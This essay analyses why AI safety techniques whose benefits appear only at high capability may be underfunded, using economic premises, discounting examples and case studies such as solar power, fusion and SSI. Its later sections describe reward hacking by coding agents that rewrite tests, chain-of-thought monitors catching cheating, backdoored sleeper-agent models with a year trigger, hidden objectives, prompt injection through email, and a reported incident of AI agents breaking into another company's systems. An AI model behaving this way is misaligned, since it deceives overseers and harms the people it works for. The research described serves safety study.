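# Whether AI safety techniques attract investment when their benefits appear only at high capability

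## The argument and the ideas it rests on

AI safety research produces safety techniques, which are methods for making an AI system less likely to cause serious harm or for finding out whether it would. Developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, pay for part of this work, and governments and charities pay for part. They invest money, computing power or researchers' time now for a later benefit.

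Some techniques repay that investment quickly because they help turn an AI model into a product that people will buy. Others may bring investors little until AI capability (the difficulty and variety of tasks a system can complete) is much higher than it is today. The worry is that these techniques will attract too little money, or attract it too late to be ready when the systems they are meant for arrive.

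Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, so that it gives more of the answers people prefer. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Scalable oversight methods help people judge AI work that is too difficult for them to check unaided. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older forum post about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can), gives the reason for expecting scalable oversight to become important at high capability: the usual methods rely on human supervision, and people cannot reliably supervise a system more capable than they are.

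High capability is not far off. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research itself are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), an earlier METR study estimated that the developer Anthropic's rate of improvement on well-defined tasks in October 2026 was about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), although Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence from the published version. Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that on real work inside OpenAI and Google, AI manages much shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest.

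### Five premises and a conclusion

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Technologies that improve gradually do so because each unfinished version earns a return that helps to pay for the next.
2. Some safety techniques earn their investor almost nothing until AI capability is high.
3. What those techniques produce is averted harm, and the investor captures only a small share of its value.
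4. The lateness of a return itself lowers the amount people will invest to get it.
5. No other payer, such as a government, a charity or an insurer, fills the gap in time.

Therefore these techniques get too little investment, or get it too late.

The idea that unfinished versions of a technology pay for themselves comes from a dispute over how abruptly advanced AI will arrive. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that people generally work out a slightly worse version of a thing before the thing itself. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* spells out the economic point that the slightly worse version is usually still worth having. An intermediate return is income or some other private benefit from a version not yet good enough for its main purpose. The argument about safety concerns techniques that lack intermediate returns, so it depends on those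 returns having driven progress in other technologies. If gradual technologies owe their progress mostly to public grants or curiosity, for example, then the lack of early income holds a safety technique back less than it seems.

A late-paying technique brings its investor little benefit until capability is high. Many such techniques may not be worth having. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* assumes that future systems will be, to a significant extent, scaled-up versions of present ones, and doubts that a safety method showing no sign of working on current models will succeed on later ones. That is a fair objection to speculative proposals, but the premise is about income, and a technique can show early evidence of working without earning anything early. For example, a method of scalable oversight can work well in an experiment this year, on a task that researchers have made artificially hard to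 check, and still earn nothing because customers can check most of what they buy.

Averted harm is damage that a precaution prevented. The captured share is the part of a technique's total benefit that reaches whoever paid for it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, observe that private actors have weaker reasons to invest in safety where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the further harm falls on the victim, who may never have bought anything from the developer.

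*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms. It finds that the supplier may underinvest even in preventing ordinary commercial errors, because the firms do not fully pay it for the surplus its safety work creates. Competition among the firms, however, generally pushes their own safety spending above the level that would maximise the industry's profit. The paper leaves out catastrophic risks, so its model cannot show how large the supplier's underinvestment would be for severe harms.

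The premise that no one else will pay is the one events could most easily overturn, since one large and prompt funder would be enough. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) strongly suspects that exploratory safety research is undersupplied, because it has high upfront fixed costs and spillovers, meaning benefits to people who did not pay for it. The paper therefore regards public grants as essential. This inference rests on the general economics of research and does not establish whether actual grants are too small or too slow.

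*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a forum post from 2026, presents much of the argument along with a consideration against it. In its simplified model, developers spend as much on safety as their commercial incentives justify. Until recently those incentives were quite low for any work relevant to existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster). They rose after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems. The post distinguishes "ambitious alignment moonshots", long-range attempts to make very capable systems safe, from other safety work because they have little effect on how many visible warning signs appear. If the post is right, a premise of the argument can be true of a technique one year and false the next, and it can be false of most safety work but still true of the most ambitious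 part.

### Payoff curves

The differences between techniques are easier to see on a graph. A technique's payoff curve shows the yearly private return it brings its investor at each level of AI capability, with capability on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis.

A technique's curve rises early if the technique fixes faults that customers already notice. Tsoy's example is a travel agency whose chatbot gives unqualified legal advice to someone asking about a cancelled booking. This already harms the agency's reputation with present models, so the agency will pay now for more safety training, either doing it itself with its own data or buying it from the model's supplier. A technique whose benefits come late has a curve that stays close to zero for a long stretch and then climbs.

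Let $V(c)$ be the total benefit to everybody of having the technique at capability $c$, and let $s$ be the share the investor captures. The private return is then $sV(c)$ minus whatever the investor gives up by using the technique. For a developer, that loss is the alignment tax, meaning the performance, money or time given up to make a system safe. It is separate from the cost of inventing the technique. A method might take years and a lot of money to develop but cost nothing to run, or it might be easy to invent but very slow to run.

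Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats the tax as usefulness that a developer gives up for safety, and assumes the developer will give up only so much. One intervention might reduce usefulness as much as a 20% slowdown of all the developer's work, so a technique with a lower tax provides more safety for the same sacrifice. Redwood Research adds that this model fails when a developer is under pressure from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The developer will then adopt whatever satisfies them, and may not use an effective technique with a low tax if none of them has asked for it.

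A benefit curve that is flat and then steep does not by itself keep investors away. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a gun that would be a hundred times more useful if its bullets went just over 500 metres a second than if they went just under. Manufacturers whose guns reached 100 would work on the faster gun in advance, without waiting for intermediate speeds to become profitable, up to the point where it cost nearly a hundred times more to produce. AI Impacts describes this as a theoretical argument and does not know how well supported it is, though nuclear weapons seem to fit. In the gun example, the buyer pays the manufacturer for the improvement, so the manufacturer's $s$ is high. Without a paying buyer, the manufacturer would have much less reason to start early, even if it foresaw the jump in value.

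### Lateness and captured share in numbers

Two hypothetical techniques each cost 40 today and return a total of 100 over five years. Technique A returns 20 at the end of each year, while technique B returns the full 100 at the end of year five. An investor with a discount rate of 15% a year values 115 next year the same as 100 now, and so divides a payment due in $t$ years by $1.15^t$. This makes A worth about 67 today and B about 50. Both figures exceed 40, so the investor funds both techniques, even though the delay halves B's value.

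Now suppose the investor captures all of A's benefits, through customers, but only 30% of B's benefit, which is averted harm. A is still worth 67 to the investor, but B is worth only about 15. Since B costs 40, the investor turns it down, even though its whole benefit is worth 50 at the same discount rate.

It would be wrong to put that refusal down to the delay. At a 30% share, B would fail even if its entire benefit arrived tomorrow, because 30 is less than 40. The delay makes the difference only at middling shares, as the investor's valuations show:

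| Captured share | A | B | B's 100 with no delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67 | 50 | 100 |
| 60% | 40.2 | 30 | 60 |
| 30% | 20 | 15 | 30 |

In the 60% row, B fails to cover its cost, though it would succeed with either handicap alone. It would be worth 60 if its benefit came promptly, and 50 if the benefit came late but was captured in full. A has the same total and the same captured share, but it just covers its cost because its money comes in along the way. B needs a captured share of about 80% to cover its cost, compared with 40% if there were no delay.

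A long enough delay can deter investment even if the investor captures the whole benefit. At a discount rate of 15% a year, a benefit of 100 is worth less than 40 today if it is more than about six and a half years away. If the wait is five years, its value falls below 40 at discount rates above roughly 20%.

The wait depends on how fast capability grows, because the payoff depends on the level of capability rather than the date. If progress were twice as fast and B's benefit came after two and a half years, B would be worth about 70 in total and about 42 to an investor with a 60% share, so the investor would fund it after all. The researchers would also have half as long to make it work.

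### Too little, and too late

Complaints about safety funding often mix three claims: that safety gets less funding than capability work does, that it gets less than its social value warrants, and that it arrives later than people need it. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false.

Spending much more on capability than on safety does not by itself show that safety is underfunded. A city spends far more on roads than on traffic lights, but it may still have enough traffic lights. Developers might likewise put twenty times as much into capability as into safety and still fund every safety project worth its cost, finishing each one before the systems that required it appeared.

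Safety gets less than its social value warrants if the next unit of spending on it would avert harm worth more than that unit costs. This can happen even when a developer spends more on safety than on capability and has an adequate version of every technique ready when it is needed. The developer may still have passed up a cheap year of further work that would have halved some technique's failure rate, and society would be worse off for the omission.

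A safety technique can arrive late even when no investor spends less on it than the evidence warrants. Some research consists of steps that have to follow one another, and extra money shortens them only a little. Suppose investors judge from the best evidence they have that the systems requiring a certain technique are ten years away. They give an eight-year programme all the money it can usefully absorb, which is more than anyone is spending on capability. If the systems then arrive in five years, the technique will be three years late.

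The argument concludes that safety techniques receive too little investment relative to their social value, and receive it too late. Comparing safety and capability budgets cannot establish this. If investors capture only a small share of a technique's benefits and no one else makes up the difference, they will underinvest relative to its social value, even if all the benefits arrive immediately. A late payoff makes the underinvestment worse and can also delay the research, because an investor who waits until the payoff begins to rise starts when people already need the results.

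## Whether intermediate returns drive gradual progress

Money for improving a technology can come from sales of the current version or from investors who expect a later version to repay them. A workshop can buy a better lathe with last year's profit, but a drug company that spends ten years developing a molecule relies on expected sales, because the molecule earns nothing until a regulator approves it.

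The argument's first premise is that gradual technologies improve because each unfinished version earns a return from present sales. If expected sales attract investment equally well, a safety technique without early income has no particular disadvantage, as long as someone expects to be paid for it eventually.

The two are hard to separate in practice because early sales are also evidence. A bank that cannot judge a new battery can still check how many orders its maker has. The developer of a technology with no early sales therefore lacks both cash and the easiest proof that the technology works.

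### Jumps in value that investors can foresee

Some people expect AI's importance to jump because value can rise suddenly even when technology improves smoothly. Boats might get a little better every year, for example, but matter very little until one can reach the next island. AI Impacts calls this the payoff-threshold argument and replies to it with the example of a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful just above 500 metres a second.

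Suppose today's gun fires at 100 metres a second and sells for \$100, and buyers would pay \$10,000 for one that exceeded 500. Manufacturers know this, so they invest in the faster gun as soon as they think they can build it for less than \$10,000. If the first one costs \$9,000 to make, the speed of guns jumps fivefold, but the buyer and the maker have only \$1,000 of gain to divide between them. The larger gains come later and more gradually, as the cost falls.

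In this story, nobody sells a gun that fires at 300 metres a second. The reply directly challenges the first premise because it describes how technology could advance without any intermediate returns.

It is unclear how strong this theoretical argument is. Nuclear weapons, its one supporting case, brought a sudden leap in explosive power per unit of mass but no obvious leap in cost-effectiveness. AI Impacts also finds that advances equal to more than about ten years of progress at the earlier rate are rare, with around five verified examples. Their rarity is weak evidence for the argument. Jumps might be rare because investors foresee them and start early, or because most technologies consist of many small parts that engineers improve one at a time.

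### Christiano and Yudkowsky on weak early versions

In September 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated in an online chat whether very powerful AI would have weaker, profitable predecessors. Christiano expected that it would, while Yudkowsky thought it might well come from an odd prototype that had made no money.

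Christiano argues that the size of the next improvement in a field depends on how much money people have already spent there. A newcomer can make a big improvement cheaply in a field where people have spent little, but once they have spent billions, somebody has already found the easy improvements and the next one is small. He explained AlphaGo, the program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that beat the best human Go players, as the result of a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers used to set the record. In a later conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he repeated that people had invested extremely little in getting computers to play Go. He expected the relevant parts of AI to attract so much investment that no such opening would remain.

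Yudkowsky replied that a broad field can attract money without that money going to the right path. The Wright brothers' spending was tiny beside total spending on transport, and the first atomic pile was a small part of military research. The brothers had built prototypes, but those were not aircraft that flew 80% slower. The pile an hour before it became critical was a slightly worse version of the final one, but nobody could have sold it. He also asked where the earlier company was that had 95% of Amazon's ideas and 10% of its market value. He argued that Christiano's picture requires many investors to know which paths will be profitable and to fund all of them promptly, and he did not think people had behaved this way over vaccine factories before Covid-19.

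Christiano gave his best answer in forum discussions after the chat. He wrote that new technologies usually start out worse than what they replace and then improve faster, and that in fields that matter to many people, they attract substantial investment well before they overtake the old technology. His examples were solar power, fusion, digital computers and early cars. A critic replied that poor cars existed for years and drew little attention, and that an investor in the horse trade who relied on the smooth progress of horses would have lost everything once cars became good.

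The two men agreed more than the tone of the chat suggests. Christiano accepted that jumps happen and, according to Astral Codex Ten, gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. They disagree about how thoroughly investors cover the promising paths.

Christiano's examples differ in whether the early versions earned money. Rich enthusiasts bought early cars, but fusion has never sold any electricity, so its funding must come from governments or from investors who expect future sales. Christiano claims that investment arrives before a technology overtakes its rivals, which can be true whether or not the early versions earn anything.

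In the chat, Christiano also forecast the value of Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI had just released. He guessed that it would start below \$10 million a year and double annually, which implies less than \$200 million in 2025. In December 2025 Anthropic put the annualised revenue of its own coding tool, Claude Code, at \$1 billion. Growth was much steeper than he guessed, but it did pass through a series of weaker products that programmers paid for, which is the part of his view that matters here.

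### The experience curve

The best-known evidence that early versions help to produce later ones is the experience curve. The engineer T. P. Wright noticed in 1936 that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about a fifth each time the total number built doubled. Researchers have since fitted the same form to many products:

$$C = C_0 \cdot x^{-b}$$

Here $C$ is the cost of one unit, $x$ is cumulative output (the total number of units all makers have produced), $C_0$ is the cost when $x$ equals 1, and $b$ sets how steeply the cost falls. Doubling $x$ multiplies the cost by $2^{-b}$. With $b = 0.32$ that factor is 0.80, so each doubling cuts the cost by 20%.

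Suppose a solar panel costs \$5.00 per watt when the industry has made 1,000 megawatts in total. At 2,000 megawatts it costs \$4.00, and at 4,000 it costs \$3.20. The industry must double its total production for each 20% reduction, so costs fall more slowly unless annual output keeps growing.

Somebody has to buy panels while they are still expensive. If panels are worth only \$1.00 per watt to most customers as a source of ordinary electricity, most will not buy until about 148,000 megawatts have been made and the price has fallen that far. The panels made before then will have cost a total of roughly \$64 billion more than they would have at \$1.00 per watt. Customers who value the panels more highly than most will cover some of this extra cost, and that part is an intermediate return. Somebody else must pay the rest, or production will stop before the price reaches \$1.00.

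### Solar cells

Solar cells had customers almost from the start, even at very high prices. Bell Laboratories demonstrated a practical silicon cell in 1954. *Why did renewables become so cheap so fast?* (Roser, 2020) gives a 1956 price of \$1,865 per watt in 2019 dollars, which was too expensive for households but not for satellites. Vanguard 1 carried solar cells into orbit in 1958. They were worth the price on a spacecraft that had to run for years without servicing, because the alternative was a battery that soon went flat.

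In the early 1970s the chemist Elliot Berman, with money from the oil company Exxon, set out to make solar cells for use on the ground. His company cut the price from about \$100 a watt to about \$20, in prices of the time, by dropping refinements that only spacecraft needed, according to John Perlin's history *From Space to Earth* (1999). The customers again had poor alternatives. They were owners of offshore oil platforms that needed warning lights, coastguards with buoys to light, and telephone companies with relay stations on remote hills.

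These niches were far too small to support the industry until it could supply the grid. Governments provided much of that support. Japan began subsidising rooftop systems in 1994, and Germany's renewable energy law of 2000 guaranteed owners of solar panels about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for twenty years, several times the wholesale price. Chinese manufacturers then built very large factories to meet the demand. According to Roser's figures, the price of a module fell from \$106 per watt in 1976 to \$0.38 in 2019, or about 20% for each doubling of cumulative capacity.

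Each generation of solar cells did earn money, as the first premise requires, but solar power did not pay its own way. From the 1990s on, much of the money came in because governments wanted cleaner power and subsidized it. A panel's owner cannot charge other people for the carbon dioxide emissions it prevents, and German electricity customers were in effect paying on those people's behalf.

Studies that break down the fall in solar costs by cause also don't attribute most of it to practice. *Beyond the learning curve* (Nemet, 2006) used a cost model for 1980 to 2001 and attributed about 43% of the fall to larger factories, 30% to more efficient cells and 12% to cheaper silicon. Learning from experience only weakly explained these changes. Some of the gain in efficiency came from university and government laboratories, and the solar industry got its silicon largely from a supply chain that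 had developed to serve computer chip makers.

*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) sorts the causes of falling solar module costs into research, economies of scale and learning by doing. Public and private research mattered most until 2001. After that, economies of scale mattered almost as much, and learning by doing contributed less than either. Sales still matter in this account, because a growing market gives companies a reason to do research and build bigger plants. Companies respond to the sales they expect as well as to last year's profit.

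### When cheapness causes output

An experience curve does not show that rising output made the cost fall. People buy more of a thing when it gets cheaper, so a fall in cost also raises output, and the two move together whichever causes the other.

The size of the possible error is easy to work out. Let cost fall at a steady 10% a year thanks to laboratory research, and assume that production teaches nobody anything. Let demand respond so that each 1% fall in cost raises output by 2%, and let output also grow by 10% a year for unrelated reasons, such as rising incomes. Output then grows by 30% a year, and so, after a while, does cumulative output. Cost is proportional to $e^{-0.1t}$ and cumulative output to $e^{0.3t}$. Eliminating time gives

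$$C \propto x^{-0.1/0.3} = x^{-1/3}$$

which is an experience curve with a fall of 21% per doubling. That is almost exactly the figure for solar modules, in a world where experience does nothing at all.

Separating cause from effect requires a case where output rose for reasons unrelated to cost. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) uses American military production in the Second World War. The armed forces would have ordered tanks and aircraft for the war whether or not they were getting cheaper. The paper attributes roughly half of the fall in cost to growing experience and the other half to a trend that would have continued anyway.

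If the same split held for another technology, having no early customers would forfeit much of the cost reduction, but not all of it. A cost that would have fallen a hundredfold with both influences would fall about tenfold with only one, because percentage declines compound. No one knows whether the split holds for AI safety research. A method for checking a model's work isn't manufactured, so the equivalent of production experience would be engineers using the method every day and finding out where it fails.

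### Technologies that people funded without product income

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of heavy spending before any return. The Manhattan Project cost the United States about \$2 billion in 1940s dollars, and no earlier sales of weaker atomic bombs helped fund it. The government was both the investor and the customer, so it expected to receive the benefit itself.

Even so, governments did not commit large sums until they had evidence. The first American government grant for the work, in 1940, was \$6,000. Officials changed their minds largely because a British committee calculated, by the summer of 1941, that a bomb needed only about ten kilograms of the right kind of uranium. A believable estimate persuaded them to fund the work, much as customer orders persuade investors to fund a battery company.

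Fusion has gone much longer without a sale. Governments have paid for research since the 1950s, and the Fusion Industry Association counted nearly \$10 billion of investment in private fusion companies by mid-2025. Microsoft agreed in 2023 to buy electricity from a plant that Helion had not yet built, and Google made a similar agreement with Commonwealth Fusion Systems in 2025. These contracts bring in little cash before the plants run, but investors can see from them that someone will pay for the electricity if the plants work.

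Public money for fusion was less reliable. In 1976, US government planners drew up several budgets for developing a working reactor and warned that the lowest might never lead to a practical one. Actual spending later fell below that level. The physics is also very hard, and more money might not have produced a reactor by now. Still, politicians cutting the budget had no current customers to answer to, and a safety technique whose benefits come late would be vulnerable in the same way.

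Quantum computing companies have a little revenue. IonQ reported \$43 million for 2024, mostly from customers who wanted to experiment with its machines or buy one for research. PsiQuantum has tried to skip the small machines and build a large, error-corrected one directly, and raised \$1 billion for this in September 2025. Its investors are doing roughly what AI Impacts expects of the gun manufacturers.

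The early AGI laboratories began in much the same position. DeepMind started in 2010 and had no product of its own when Google bought it in 2014, reportedly for £400 million. Google kept supporting it, and in 2019 DeepMind's parent waived £1.1 billion of its debt. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit with \$1 billion of pledges, of which it received roughly \$130 million. Microsoft invested \$1 billion in 2019, a year before OpenAI sold access to a model.

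OpenAI, then, did not need intermediate returns to get started, but they seem to have contributed a lot to the scale of later investment. Microsoft's next big commitment, reportedly \$10 billion, came in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT showed that millions of people wanted the product. The first premise looks stronger as a claim about how fast investment grows than about whether it starts at all.

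### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, seems to be the company that tests the premise most directly, since it has safety in its name and planned to do without intermediate returns. According to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises \$2b*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report from early 2025, the company said it would release no product until it had built superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field. It had about 20 employees. Investors were putting in about \$2 billion at a valuation of \$30 billion, six times the figure of the previous September, and the main reason they gave was Sutskever himself, whose record served as evidence in place of sales.

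SSI raised much more money in 2026. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reports that Nvidia took a substantial stake in July, when SSI still had no product, and that SSI expected the money to increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months. By late August, SSI had raised a total of \$7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

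The \$7 billion that SSI raised without a sale is weaker evidence against the first premise than it first appears. A Hebrew article, Globes' *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה*, puts Nvidia's part at about \$5 billion and says the money will probably return to Nvidia when SSI buys its processors. If so, the largest investor gets an early return through chip sales, even if SSI never builds superintelligence.

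The other investors may be losing patience too. According to the same article, several are thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. One, Gavin Baker of the fund Atreides, said that SSI planned to launch its first language model by the end of August 2026. If it does, the original plan will have lasted about two years without product income, even with \$7 billion and one of the most admired researchers in the field.

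It is also doubtful how much of this is investment in safety. Sutskever says the model will focus on safety, reliability and human values. The experts Globes consulted think its real advance is that it keeps learning while people use it, and they are not at all sure SSI has made a safer model. SSI's shareholders own part of whatever the model earns, and it could earn a great deal without being safer than its rivals.

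### Expected returns in place of intermediate ones

Expected returns can motivate at least some investors for a while, even without intermediate returns. In the cases above, the funders expected to own the result, use it, or earn something on the side.

SSI's valuation illustrates how ownership can justify investing in a distant and unlikely payoff. Globes reports that the company was valued at \$32 billion in its latest funding round. For an investor who discounts the future at 15% a year and expects to wait five years, the company's expected worth must reach about \$64 billion by then. If the investor gives it a 5% chance of succeeding, success has to be worth about \$1.3 trillion. The bet is very risky but coherent, because shareholders own everything that success brings.

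A safety technique might have the same 5% chance of averting \$1.3 trillion of harm in five years, but its owner might be able to collect only 1% of that benefit. The investor who would pay \$32 billion for the company would then pay \$320 million for the technique. The wait and the odds are the same, so the whole difference comes from the share of the benefit that the owner collects.

\$320 million would still pay for a lot of research. A developer could rationally fund a cheap technique even if it collected only a hundredth of the value, and many AI safety ideas are cheap to try. The shortfall matters most for work that needs large amounts of computing power or a large team for many years.

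A technique whose benefits arrive late also needs a substitute for early evidence that it works. Fusion researchers can compare the energy a reaction releases with the energy put in, and quantum engineers can count errors, so outsiders can follow progress for decades without seeing a product. For a technique meant for systems that do not exist yet, researchers have to construct a similar measure. For example, they can test whether a method helps non-experts catch mistakes that normally only experts would see. If investors do not believe that such a test predicts anything about later systems, the technique has no customers and no convincing evidence of progress.

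The first premise is therefore too strong. Income from unfinished versions often funds gradual technologies, but governments and patient investors have funded others for years without it, and even solar power needed someone to pay for it who valued more than the electricity it produced. A technique whose benefits come late can attract investment in the same way if somebody expects to capture enough of its eventual value.

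A developer would most likely profit from a safety technique through the AI system itself. Suppose a future model can design a chemical plant, but no customer will build the plant until someone can check the design. A scalable oversight method that made the check possible would be worth a share of the revenue from every design the developer sold, so the developer would have reason to start work on it years ahead. A method that only lowered the chance of a disaster for people living near the plant would add much less to the price of a design.

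## Which AI safety techniques pay before capability is high

Most safety techniques already earn or save developers something. The argument's second premise is that some techniques earn almost nothing until capability is high. Few techniques fit that description entirely, but many have parts that do. Work that helps a model sell today often goes by the same name as work that would stop a far more capable model from doing serious harm, and a developer can pay for only the part that helps sales.

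### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as safety research. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, a 2017 paper by a team from OpenAI and DeepMind that included Paul Christiano, describes a way to train AI systems towards goals that nobody could write down as a formula. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the system then practises getting high scores from the reward model. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of one person's time, a simulated robot could do a backflip.

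Simulated backflips have no commercial value, but the method used to train them also fixed a commercial problem with language models. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, continued whatever text it received, so it might respond to a question with more questions, as if continuing a quiz sheet. To make InstructGPT, OpenAI had about 40 contractors write good answers for GPT-3 to imitate and then rank the model's own answers. A reward model learned from these rankings which answers the contractors preferred.

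*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that people preferred the largest InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

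The same paper measured an alignment tax. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training. Anthropic reported the same year that feedback training lowered the test scores of its small models but raised those of its large ones. The technique's alignment tax was therefore small from the start and may have been negative for large models.

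Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, judge that the largest benefit developers get from such methods is greater usefulness. Fewer offensive replies are another benefit. Very little of the benefit appears only at higher capability, because the methods become less effective as the work gets harder to judge.

### Filters, robustness and tests of dangerous abilities

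A filter is usually a small separate model that reads requests and answers and blocks harmful ones. Robustness research makes the main model harder to trick. In adversarial training, for example, developers search for inputs that make the model misbehave, then train it to handle them.

Businesses pay for protection against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text an AI agent reads. For example, an email might contain a hidden instruction to forward the company's payroll file. Few companies will give an agent access to their payroll if a stranger's email can take control of the agent, so a developer that prevents the attack can sell to more customers.

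Other filters only cost money. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers* tested a filter against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The filter cut the success rate of attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, but raised the cost of running the model by about 24%. Weber and Renbarger (2026) report in *Anthropic's Throwdown on AI Safety Almost Got Lost* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since put the cost of the bioweapons filter at about 5%, and that he said not every developer would do such work unless the law required it. A hospital that uses the model to schedule appointments gains nothing from the filter, and most of the people the filter protects are not customers.

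Filters that block weapons requests become more valuable as models become more able to help attackers. Commercial work still makes these filters easier to build, because engineers who have built a fast filter against prompt injection already know much of what they need.

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could do serious harm if asked to. Testers might have it attack a practice computer network, and they often give it tools and extra training first to avoid underestimating it. A developer can show the results to regulators and large customers. Delaney and colleagues add that the extra training may teach the developer how to make its systems more capable in general.

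However, the same incentives favour easy tests. A developer gains by passing an evaluation and loses money if the evaluation blocks a profitable release, which is when the public most needs a strict one. Hiring outside testers only partly solves this, because developers may prefer testers who set easier tests.

### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers look for patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to ideas people can recognise. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found such patterns, which they call features, for unsafe code, bias and deception in a medium-sized language model. Turning a feature up or down changed what the model did. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that these results showed only that the method could plausibly improve safety.

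Interpretability companies currently earn income from debugging models and from scientific research. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) describes how the interpretability company Goodfire examined a biological model made by another firm, Prima Mente, and identified a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire also retrains models by targeting specific internal parts. Laws that require companies to explain automated decisions could create further demand for interpretability.

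It is less clear that interpretability has improved any leading AI product by much. Developers may instead fund it because it gives young researchers well-defined projects with quick results, and because good papers help with hiring. Delaney and colleagues also suspect that Anthropic's particular values and history strongly affected the amount of published work, since Anthropic wrote 12 of the papers they counted.

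Examining a model's internals to find a hidden aim behind good behaviour becomes valuable only at higher capability. At present, a developer can learn most of what its customers care about by watching what the model does. If a model could recognise every test and pass it on purpose, examining its internals might be the only check left.

### Reward hacking and readable reasoning

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing the task it is meant to measure. For example, a coding agent that has to make a program pass its tests may rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. Programmers notice this and complain, so AI companies compete to reduce it. When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models in May 2025, it advertised that they took such shortcuts 65% less often than their predecessor on tasks prone to this behavior.

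That kind of repair relies on somebody recognising the cheat, whereas *MONA*, a 2025 paper by Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, deals with cheats that nobody recognises. Ordinary training rewards a system for the final outcome, so the system can learn to take an innocent-looking early step that makes a later trick possible. MONA rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how promising an overseer finds it. A step that only sets up a trick the overseer does not understand gets no reward, but neither does a brilliant step the overseer does not understand, so the developer loses the value of that step. This loss grows as systems come to know more than their overseers.

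Most leading models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a second model could catch cheating by reading this reasoning. In one set of coding tasks, a monitor that read the reasoning caught 95% of the cases of cheating, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only the actions.

Readable reasoning helps developers debug models and guard their own systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitoring all the company's internal uses of frontier models with tools, and measuring during training how reliably monitors can detect misbehaviour. So far developers have had to do little to keep reasoning readable, because models trained on human text tend to reason in it. But a developer might one day find that a model reasons better or more cheaply in a form people cannot read, and keeping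 the reasoning readable would then mean selling a worse product.

### Scalable oversight

In debate, a form of scalable oversight, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that people can recognise a flaw once it is pointed out, even if they would not have found it alone. Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without one. However, the researchers had to withhold the stories to make the questions hard, and a real customer would have read the stories instead of using debate.

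Iterated amplification builds up oversight in stages. A person assisted by many copies of a trusted AI system can usually do better than they could alone. A new model learns to imitate this team, and copies of it assist the person in the next round. If each new model is as trustworthy as the last, the final model could be both very capable and safe. The method has had little commercial use in this form.

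Simpler related techniques do save money. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, a model judges answers against written principles, replacing some paid raters. OpenAI trained a model to criticise code and found in 2024 that contractors preferred its criticisms to other people's 63% of the time when the mistakes were naturally occurring. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to favour methods that are closer to ready for use, because the benefits come sooner and are more certain.

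### Misaligned test models and scheming

Some researchers deliberately train untrustworthy models to test safety techniques on them. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with hidden weaknesses when it gave 2024. The bad behaviour largely survived the usual safety training. Anthropic later gave four teams a model with a concealed objective, and three of them identified the objective.

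A deliberately bad model is hard to sell. According to Delaney and colleagues, research on such models may also alarm the public and make regulation more likely. It could even expose a developer to a finding of negligence, because the developer would have known how its products might fail. The benefit comes later, if a technique tested on such models removes hidden aims from a real one.

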